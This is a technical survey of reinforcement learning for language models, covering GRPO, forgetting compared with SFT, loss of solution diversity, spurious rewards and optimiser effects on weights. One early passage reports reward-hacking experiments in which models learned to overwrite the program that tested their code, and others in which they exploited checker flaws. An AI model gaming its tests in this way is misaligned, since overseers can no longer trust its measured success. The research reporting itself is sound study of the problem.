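If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets every answer wrong in 85% of groups of 16.

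*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* applies the same arithmetic to different ways of solving one problem. If the model uses a method with probability $p$, the method appears at least once in a group of $K$ answers with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, or about $Kp$ when $p$ is very small. A method used in one of every thousand answers appears in 1.6% of groups of 16. When a group contains other correct methods but not this one, their scores rise and the softmax lowers the missing method's probability. Because answers share weights in a network, reinforcing one answer can still make similar unsampled answers more likely.

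Experiments with faulty checkers directly test this dependence on sampling. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checker also accepted wrong answers that had a particular feature. When that feature was the word "python", the model's true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the feature was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much extra reward the feature brought and how often the model had produced it before training.

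Earlier training can change what the model is likely to try. In experiments by Gupta and Joshi, models could overwrite the program that tested their code. Six models first learned to imitate worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Without this imitation stage, two of eight models also learned to cheat, but their true reward levelled off. These are too few models to estimate reliably how often the examples lead to cheating.

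### Less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers, so it can teach an answer that the base model would almost never produce. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on maths and chemistry questions, software tool use, and a simulated robot task of picking up a can. The language model was Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded success and had no KL penalty, so the objective did not penalise moving away from the starting policy.

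The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on the new task and on unrelated abilities. For the language model, these abilities included general knowledge, following instructions and programming. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on the unrelated abilities hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial forgetting, most clearly in maths. The SFT answers for maths and chemistry came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so the size of the difference in forgetting may depend on how much those models' answers differed from Qwen's.

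GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the gap. Under GRPO, the model trains on its own answers and is penalised for wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by comparing four objectives on the chemistry task.

| Objective | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Model in training | Yes | Low |
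| 1–0 REINFORCE | Model in training | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| SFT | Other models | No | High |

The 1–0 version of REINFORCE, which samples answers from the current model and imitates the correct ones, behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which compares correct answers with incorrect ones from another model, behaved like SFT. On-policy sampling therefore accounted for the difference between the two groups of methods, at least on this task.

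### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the tuned model $\pi$ has moved from the base model $\pi_0$, measured by KL divergence on the new task. The direction matters. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is large when the tuned model rarely gives answers that the base model gave often, whereas $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is large when the tuned model often gives answers that the base model rarely gave.

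Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often and the tuned model gives one of them 99% of the time. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is 1.61 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is 0.64. If the tuned model never gives the other answer, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ becomes infinite, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ rises only to 0.69.

To test many possible predictors, the researchers built a task small enough that they could train a network on it to convergence hundreds of times. A small network first learned to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits. Any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so a 6 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

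Forgetting followed a single curve in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, whether the network had learned from rewards or from labels. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ and at most 0.58 for measures of weight change. In the language models, the fit with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

If forgetting depends on distance from the base network rather than on the algorithm, SFT with suitable labels should forget as little as reinforcement learning. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate the correct labelling closest to the base network. This labelling keeps the ratios between the base network's probabilities for the acceptable digits and gives the other digits no probability. SFT on labels drawn from this oracle forgot less than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network trained with rewards matched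 reinforcement learning.

The paper defines the oracle $q$ by minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|q)$. Strictly, this divergence is infinite for every fully correct labelling if the base network gives wrong digits any probability. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|\pi_0)$ avoids this and gives the labelling described above.

### How recent the data must be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the change in accuracy on the training task, then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points.

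| Training task | GRPO | REINFORCE | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +18.4 / −3.4 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +25.2 / −27.8 |
| General knowledge | +14.6 / +0.2 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +11.1 / −38.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +60.4 / +0.5 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +25.5 / −36.4 |

GRPO normally included a KL penalty in these experiments, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, which has no advantage estimate, also forgot little. The arithmetic puzzles are weaker evidence of this, because models learned much less from REINFORCE than from GRPO on that task and so had less opportunity to forget.

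The researchers also tested how recent the model's own answers had to be. In "Self-SFT", the initial model answered each prompt five times and then trained on the correct answers for two epochs. This caused severe forgetting. When Llama 3.2 1B learned general knowledge this way, its accuracy on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 points when it trained with GRPO.

That result is surprising if closeness to the base model determines how much a model forgets. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough network, Self-SFT would converge to the initial model's own distribution over correct answers, as the oracle did in the digit task. In the actual run, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. The model probably fitted the few answers it was trained on instead of the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but then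 Self-SFT did not reach the same accuracy on the new task.

In tests with two Qwen models, training on new answers generated at the start of each epoch matched or exceeded the target accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. The data therefore did not have to come from the current policy at every step, but data from the initial policy alone were not enough.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between distance and forgetting than the digit task suggests. Across their models, methods and tasks, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ correlated with forgetting on other tasks at 0.52. This figure pools tasks whose typical divergences differ by a factor of up to 300, so it could be low even if divergence predicted forgetting well within each task. Comparisons within one task don't have this problem. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned general knowledge, SFT moved it three times as far as Self-SFT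 (9.2 against 3.0) but caused slightly less forgetting.

### Why learning something new can displace something old

One possible explanation involves KL divergences between the trained policy $\pi$ and a target policy $\pi^*$, instead of the base model. SFT on samples from the target minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. SFT is usually expected to spread probability over everything the target does, and reinforcement learning to concentrate on part of it, which would make reinforcement learning forget more.

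Chen and colleagues modelled forgetting with bell curves on a line, where one peak of the target represented old knowledge and the other a new task. When the learner had only one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT. By the time each method had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, reinforcement learning had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one and SFT had lost 0.64. When the learner started with a second, spare peak, reinforcement learning moved that peak to the new task and left the first almost intact, whereas SFT lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old knowledge. Even with a spare peak, reinforcement learning began to forget if the new task was too far from it.

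Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Suppose a model gives an old behaviour probability $\beta$ and a new one $1-\beta$, and no output could come from both. The part of the SFT loss that depends on $\beta$ when the data show only the new behaviour is

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

This is 1.39 at $\beta=0.75$, 0.69 at $\beta=0.5$ and zero at $\beta=0$. SFT therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model represents it perfectly. Reinforcement learning towards a target that gives the old behaviour probability $\alpha$ instead minimises

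$$\beta\ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The minimum is at $\beta=\alpha$, so the model keeps the old behaviour. The theorems also cover overlapping behaviours. If the model already represents the old behaviour correctly, reinforcement learning changes it by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the distance between the old and new behaviours.

However, the comparison changes the target as well as the direction of the divergence. The reinforcement learning target includes the old behaviour, which the SFT data leave out. If SFT trained on samples from the same mixed target, its optimum would also be $\beta=\alpha$. The paper proves that adding a share $\lambda$ of old examples to the SFT data gives $\beta=\lambda$. These theorems therefore do not explain why reinforcement learning forgot so little in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, where neither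 the reward nor a KL penalty protected old abilities.

### Narrowing among correct answers

Shenfeld and colleagues state a theorem that, without a penalty and with a reward of 0 or 1, policy gradient converges to the optimal policy with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. Suppose the base model solves a geometry problem by algebra in 30% of attempts, by a drawing in 15% and by trial and error in 5%, and fails in the other 50%. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps the ratios between the methods, so it uses them in 60%, 30% and 10% of attempts.

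In practice, models often narrow to fewer solutions. The standard evidence comes from pass@$K$, the share of problems for which at least one of $K$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves each problem in half of its attempts has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@64 of nearly 100%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* reports that Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO reached a pass@1 of 34.1% and a pass@64 of 68.4%, averaged over five maths benchmarks. Adding a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct answers left pass@1 nearly unchanged at 33.9% and raised pass@64 to 73.2%. On AIME 2024, pass@64 rose from 43.3% to 56.7%, or four more of the 30 problems. Ordinary GRPO had therefore made the model less likely to find some solutions that the same base model could learn to produce.

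To observe the narrowing directly, the same paper applied GRPO without a KL penalty to a softmax policy over a small set of outputs, three of them correct. Its theorem gives the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers in one update as

$$\eta\,A^+K\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

where $\eta$ is an effective learning rate, $A^+$ is the advantage of a correct answer and $K$ is the group size. The more likely answer gains on the other, which widens the gap and speeds up the next change. In the experiment, probability concentrated on the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all outputs started equal, it concentrated on whichever correct one had turned up more often by chance.

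Treating $A^+$ as constant in the formula overstates the acceleration. With a success rate of $p$ and a large group, the GRPO advantage of a correct answer is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which falls from 1 at a success rate of 50% to 0.33 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%. The pressure to narrow is therefore strongest while the model still fails often and weakens once the model solves the problem almost every time.

### When the ratios survive

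The GRPO experiment leads to a different policy from the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues because the two use different updates. The theorem assumes that each update fully replaces the current policy with the representable policy closest to the current policy's distribution over correct answers. If it can represent any distribution, the policy in the geometry example reaches 60%, 30% and 10% in a single update. The proof allows small errors, but only if their sum is finite.

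Softmax policy gradient takes a short step towards that distribution and then calculates a new target from the changed policy. Likelier answers gain score faster, so after the step the ratio of algebra to drawing is slightly more than two to one, and the new target has this ratio too. Training to convergence on the original target would have restored the old ratio, but policy gradient replaces the target before training converges. The theorem therefore does not describe ordinary softmax updates, which moved all the probability to one good action in the three-action example.

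A KL penalty preserves the ratios between the probabilities of correct answers only if training finds all of those answers. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that learns which answers are correct from samples of the base model and then moves to the best policy under the penalty. Each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its probability in the base model, an effect the paper calls "reinforcement bias". With a penalty strength of 0.5, algebra would rise from 30% to 53%, drawing from 15% to 26%, and trial and error from 5% to 9%. Algebra gains most, but the ratios remain 6 to 3 to 1.

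The ratios do change because of what the paper calls "selection bias". A sample of 16 answers contains no trial and error 44% of the time, but contains no algebra only 0.3% of the time. If the sample contains algebra and drawing but not trial and error, training treats trial and error as wrong. The probability of trial and error then falls from 5% to 1.3% while that of algebra rises to 57%, so the ratio of algebra to trial and error grows from 6 to 44.

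| Assumptions | Effect on the ratios between correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full projection at every update, any distribution possible (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Stay the same |
| Optimum with a KL penalty, all correct answers known (Gai and colleagues) | Stay the same |
| Optimum with a KL penalty, only sampled answers known (Gai and colleagues) | Shift away from answers the sample missed |
| Small softmax steps, unequal start, no penalty (*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*) | Shift towards the likeliest answer |
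| Small softmax steps, equal start, no penalty (*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*) | Shift towards an answer favoured by chance |

Reinforcement learning can also reduce a model's variety while keeping it fairly close to the base model. In the geometry example, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is 0.69 for the policy that preserves the ratios and 1.20 for one that uses only algebra. The divergence would be much larger, 13.8, if SFT taught the model to always give a correct solution that the base model produces once in a million attempts.

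The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, the better predictor of forgetting, is more sensitive to lost answers. Shenfeld and colleagues measured low values, which suggests that their models had not narrowed very far, perhaps because their language models made only one pass through the training prompts. Narrowing and forgetting also concern different prompts, so a model could settle on algebra for every geometry problem without losing its knowledge of history.

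An explicit term in the reward can counteract the narrowing. Gai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the log of an answer's probability under the base model from the reward, but only if the answer is correct, so rare correct answers earn more. If the multiple equals the strength of the KL penalty and training finds all correct answers, the best policy makes them equally likely. They report that a practical version improved both pass@1 and pass@$K$. Applying such a bonus to wrong answers as well helped on arithmetic puzzles with many solutions but hurt on the MATH-500 benchmark.

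### Improvement from random rewards

Reinforcement learning can substantially improve a language model's accuracy even when the reward carries no information about correctness. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that did not depend on its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model.

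With random rewards, a correct answer is as likely to have a negative advantage as a positive one, so the basic policy gradient is zero on average. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it is clipped, while a probability of 90% can rise to 100%. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style like computer code, and using this style more often might improve its answers.

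Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this explanation by repeating the training with and without clipping. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because the larger part averages to zero under random rewards, while a small bias in one direction can add up over many updates.

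Another explanation is contamination, meaning the benchmark's problems were in the model's pretraining data. Researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same researchers also reported that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. Random rewards might therefore help the model recall answers it had already memorised.

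Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of such recall in a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with rewards for incorrect answers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text higher probability. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell during training while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. When they copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the original one, the original gained much of the improvement. Layers 18 to 20 were important to this effect.

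These results support the memorisation hypothesis for Qwen, but the method for identifying memorised questions is partly circular. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen for other reasons. On LiveMathBench, their uncontaminated benchmark, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan and colleagues suggest the model had learned to present its answers better, which would be a real effect of training rather than memorisation.

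Chen and colleagues instead argue that the outcome depends on how strong the model is on the training problems. A Llama model that had learned from the answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping, although training later became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker and possibly contaminated model, did not improve as much as its 7B counterpart, so contamination does not guarantee a large gain. Chen and colleagues note that the Llama model's base and R1 both show contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama result does not rule out contamination as a cause.

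Their theory also does not explain where the gains come from. It calculates how much of the useful signal random rewards remove. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, the correct answers' advantages under true rewards would sum to 3 before division by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce this sum by 3 on average, to zero. The same happens for any number of correct answers, so a stronger model may train more stably, but the theory does not explain why it would improve.

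Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. A habit specific to Qwen, or a benchmark it had memorised, could be mistaken for a general effect of reinforcement learning, even in studies that did not use random rewards.

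## Language models: how the optimiser changes the weights

Researchers train most language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They adopted it for reinforcement learning from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where plain SGD usually works badly on large language models. In reinforcement learning, however, very different optimisers can reach similar accuracy, so researchers can compare solutions that perform about equally well.

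### SGD against AdamW

In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The main runs made two passes through 35,000 maths problems, which took about 270 updates. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on programming problems and on RLVE, a collection of tasks that get harder as the model improves.

AdamW combines momentum with a separate scaling of each weight's step. Without momentum it becomes RMSProp, without the scaling it becomes SGD with momentum, and without either it becomes plain SGD. The table shows average accuracy on six maths and science benchmarks, with answers limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

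| Model and answer limit | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD with momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 29.6 |

SGD also roughly matched AdamW when PPO replaced GRPO. After 500 updates on RLVE, it was 0.6 to 1.5 points behind.

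These results show that SGD is good enough for this kind of training, but not that it is better. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and the table gives one score per setting, with no spread over random seeds. Mukherjee and colleagues also tuned the optimisers unevenly, trying five learning rates for SGD on Qwen3-8B, three for SGD with momentum and two for RMSProp, but using $10^{-6}$ for AdamW throughout.

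SGD used a learning rate of 0.1 in almost every run. On Qwen3-8B it did about as well at 1, learned less at 0.01 and crashed at 10. SGD's 0.1 can't be compared directly with AdamW's $10^{-6}$, because AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size. In one AdamW run, most weights had an effective learning rate between 1 and 10 after this division. For the same gradients, SGD at 0.1 would move those weights 10 to 100 times less than AdamW.

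Mukherjee and colleagues offer two measurements to explain why AdamW's momentum and per-weight learning rates add so little. The first is the cosine between the accumulated momentum and the new gradient, which was −0.007 in reinforcement learning and 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. The near-zero value resembles the stale momentum in agents trained from scratch. The second is the typical gradient size, $\sqrt v$, which varied 22 times less across weights in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. This measurement is less convincing, because uniformly smaller gradients would also reduce the spread without changing AdamW's steps. AdamW's effective learning rates still differed widely across weights, from about 0.1 to 100.

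### Similar scores, different weights

The trained weights differed far more than the scores. The next table shows the share of weights that stayed the same over the whole maths run and the effective rank of the changes.

| Optimiser | Unchanged, Qwen3-8B | Unchanged, Qwen3-1.7B | Effective rank, Qwen3-8B | Effective rank, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 91.30% | 91.09% | 88.5 | 87.8 |
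| RMSProp | 86.47% | 86.43% | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| SGD with momentum | 99.99% | 99.94% | 25.9 | 24.5 |
| SGD | 99.99% | 99.94% | 26.1 | 24.3 |

AdamW changed about 9% of the weights, while SGD changed at most 0.06%, or roughly a million weights in either model. Momentum made almost no difference, so AdamW's scaling of each weight's step explains the gap. Mukherjee and colleagues compute the effective rank from squared singular values and average it over the weight matrices. The reported ranks are probably percentages of the maximum, since they are nearly the same for a small model and a large one.

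Models with similar scores can have learned different solutions, because a score only counts correct answers. Two models that each solve 15 of 30 problems might solve none of the same ones. They might also solve the same problems by different methods, or behave differently on tasks that the benchmark leaves out. Models with different weights can also behave identically. If one layer is changed to double a signal and the next to halve it, the network computes the same function as before.

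Mukherjee and colleagues compared only benchmark scores, so they did not establish any other difference in behaviour, but there are hints of two in the scores. On programming problems, the SGD model's pass@1 was 8.7 points higher than the AdamW model's, but its pass@10 was only 1.6 points higher. The AdamW model could therefore solve nearly as many problems within ten attempts, but less reliably. The second possible difference is in answer length. On AIME 2024, the Qwen3-8B model trained by SGD with momentum solved 7 of the 30 problems with the shorter answer limit, and the plain SGD model solved 17. With the longer limit, they solved 18 and 19. The momentum model may have written longer answers that the shorter limit cut off.

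Statistics of the weights can also be a poor guide to accuracy. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded each weight matrix's change from its starting values after every update, and found the single direction that best described its path. Keeping only the movement along that direction preserved nearly all of the gain in maths accuracy. When they estimated the direction from the first 15% of training and extended the path in a straight line, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 71.6% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 71.5% after full training and 48.2% before training.

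A direction here is a full matrix of weight changes, which can have any rank, so the result does not conflict with AdamW's high effective rank. It suggests that much of the remaining weight change is noise, which can affect measures such as rank while hardly affecting accuracy.

### Where the changes land

Four of the five researchers behind the SGD comparison had already found that reinforcement learning with standard optimisers changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025). The changes occurred in nearly all weight matrices, and the updates had nearly full rank. Runs with different seeds, data and algorithms changed the same weights more often than chance would predict. The researchers suspected that so few weights changed mainly because the model was trained on answers close to those it already produced.

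Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, proposed a more detailed explanation with three "gates".

The KL anchor limits how much the policy changes at each step. On-policy training shifts probability between answers that the model already gives, so one update moves the policy only a little, even without a KL penalty. If the KL divergence between the policies before and after a step is at most $K$, the weights move a distance of at most about

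$$\|\Delta\theta\|\le\sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the policy's smallest sensitivity to the weights in the directions of the update.

The direction of the step then depends partly on the model's geometry, because a pretrained network is much more sensitive to some weight changes than to others. In a direction to which the network is 100 times less sensitive, the weights can move ten times as far for the same change in the policy. Zhu and colleagues argue that updates therefore avoid the principal directions of each weight matrix, which are the ones it amplifies most.

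Numerical precision makes the result look sparse. Models usually compute with 16-bit numbers, and rounding removes changes too small for this format.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a small step cannot rotate a weight matrix's principal directions very far or change its singular values much. But a small step along a principal direction would satisfy the same bounds, so the claim that updates avoid these directions depends on experiments.

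In the checkpoints examined, reinforcement learning rotated the principal directions much less than supervised fine-tuning did. It also changed fewer "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the weight matrix, than chance would predict. In a further experiment, training only the principal half of the weights slowed the change in the policy and lowered accuracy. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely matched full training.

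### Updates too small to register

The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, stores about two to three significant decimal digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near 0.01, the gap is about 0.00006, so a weight stored at one of these numbers has to move by about 0.00003 before it rounds to the next. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, a typical Adam step is about 0.000003, so the rounded weight changes only after about ten steps in the same direction.

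If the software stores the weights only in bfloat16, each of the ten steps is lost to rounding and the weight never moves. Standard training keeps a 32-bit master copy in which small steps add up, but rounds the weights to bfloat16 whenever the model computes an answer.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bfloat16 weights did not change. This is mostly because, at the learning rate used, a typical step is too small to register in weights larger than about 0.0008, and 95% to 98% of the weights were larger than that. A learning rate high enough to change many more weights would have made training unstable.

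The number format has a large effect on the measured sparsity. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the same GRPO updates to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four formats. Between consecutive synchronisations, 99.5% of the weights changed in the 32-bit format, 2.4% in FP16, 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in the 8-bit format FP8. FP16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 has finer steps.

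These changes occur over short intervals and accumulate. Over complete training runs, Zhu and colleagues found that between 36% and 92% of bfloat16 weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that it mostly disappears with 32-bit weights, although accuracy does not improve.

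Rounding may also explain much of the contrast between SGD and AdamW. Miahi and Belilovsky did not test SGD, but the effective learning rates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured imply typical gradients of roughly $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 would then take steps between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. A weight of 0.01 would need 300 to 3,000 such steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed, and the maths runs lasted about 270 steps. With AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, about 30 steps would be enough. Under SGD, therefore, only very small weights or weights with unusually large gradients should change visibly.

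The measurement probably misses many changes to small weights. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by less than 0.00001, a fixed threshold that Zhu and colleagues had already criticised. A weight near 0.0001 can move through 20 bfloat16 values, a change of almost 10%, and still count as unchanged. The threshold can hide a real change in any weight smaller than about 0.002, and at least one weight in twenty is that small in each of the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured. SGD's figure of 0.01% could therefore be a large undercount.

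The sparsity is still real, because a change lost in rounding has no effect on the model's answers. AdamW and SGD therefore produce models that differ from the base model in different weights. But the learning signal may also have reached weights that did not change.

### Rotating the weights

Zhu and colleagues argue that precision amplifies an existing bias but does not create it. To test whether the bias comes from the pretrained weights, they rewrote the weights of two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In an attention layer, one matrix produces a set of signals and another takes them as input. Applying an orthogonal rotation to the signals and undoing it in the second matrix changes the individual weights but not the output.

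They rotated layer 25 in this way. In layer 20 they also changed the order of the attention heads, which are parallel units within the layer. They trained the modified model and compared the positions of the weights that training changed with those from a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance level in layers 20 and 25 but remained high in the other layers, as it was between two ordinary runs.

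The test shows that the positions of the changes depend on how the pretrained network happens to store its function, but not that sensitivity is the reason. Reordering the heads moves every weight to a new place, so the overlap would fall even if training changed the same weights. Rotation also changes which weights are small. For example, turning the pair (0.001, 0.1) by 45 degrees gives about (−0.070, 0.071), which removes the small weight that a tiny update could have changed visibly.

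A bias caused entirely by rounding would therefore also lose its overlap after rotation. It would produce some of the other patterns too, because principal weights tend to be large and large weights need larger updates to change. A cleaner test would repeat the measurements with 32-bit weights and compare the size of the changes in each direction, instead of counting how many weights changed.

### Muon and the size of the step

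Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps the directions in the matrix of accumulated gradients but makes their strengths, the singular values, approximately equal. If three directions have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, Muon moves the weights about equally far along each. This can speed up pretraining, but it also amplifies weak directions that may contain only noise.

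Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, blamed this amplification for Muon's failure in RLVR. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on maths problems, accuracy rose steadily with AdamW but fell to nearly zero with Muon. They found that GRPO's gradients had a much lower signal-to-noise ratio than those of supervised fine-tuning. Their variant of Muon, which suppresses the weak directions, did not collapse.

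In July 2026, Ruan, Lin and colleagues obtained better results with language models that act over many steps (*When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*). Their main task was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores that gives a reward only when the agent completes a chore. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and two related methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO, which assign credit to individual actions in more detail.

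The comparison for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, used AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and Muon at $3\times10^{-5}$, with five seeds for each method. Muon raised the late-training success rate by 11 percentage points with GRPO, 24 with GiGPO and 11 with GraphGPO. The GRPO result alone is compatible with no effect, but the pooled result is statistically significant. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which a common rule of thumb treats as equivalent to AdamW's $10^{-6}$, Muon did not help consistently.

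Larger models often came close to the maximum success rate with either optimiser, so Muon mainly helped them learn faster. Tuning AdamW removed most of this speed advantage, as the results for the 3-billion-parameter model trained with GraphGPO show.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Success late in training | Average success over training | First evaluation with at least 75% success |
|---|---|---|---|
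| AdamW, $10^{-6}$ | 94.5% | 79.2% | Update 65 |
| AdamW, $3\times10^{-6}$ | 94.0% | 85.3% | Update 40 |
| Muon, $10^{-5}$ | 93.0% | 80.4% | Update 60 |
| Muon, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 93.6% | 85.6% | Update 30 |

Muon's average is much better than AdamW's when only the first and last rows are compared, but tripling AdamW's learning rate closes nearly the whole gap. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, Ruan and colleagues found that Muon at its higher rate changed the main weight matrices 3.53 times as much per step as AdamW at $10^{-6}$, so the default comparison changed the size of the step as well as the optimiser.

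To separate the effect of equalising the strengths of the directions from that of larger steps, they ran GiGPO with a version of Muon whose steps were about 0.8 times the size of AdamW's. Late success was 26%, compared with 38% for AdamW and 66% for Muon with its usual larger steps. Equalising alone was therefore not enough to produce the gain, although the control was imperfect because the rescaling also changed how the total movement was divided between layers. Larger steps do not fully explain the gain either, because AdamW lost nearly all its success with GiGPO at learning rates of $5\times10^{-6}$ and above. Part of Muon's benefit may be that it stays stable when the steps are large.

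Two studies may use Muon with the same learning rate and still change the weights by quite different amounts. For a square matrix with 2,048 rows, the basic rule moves each weight by about 0.02 times the learning rate, while a common rescaled version moves it by 0.2 times the rate. A fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate separately for each version.

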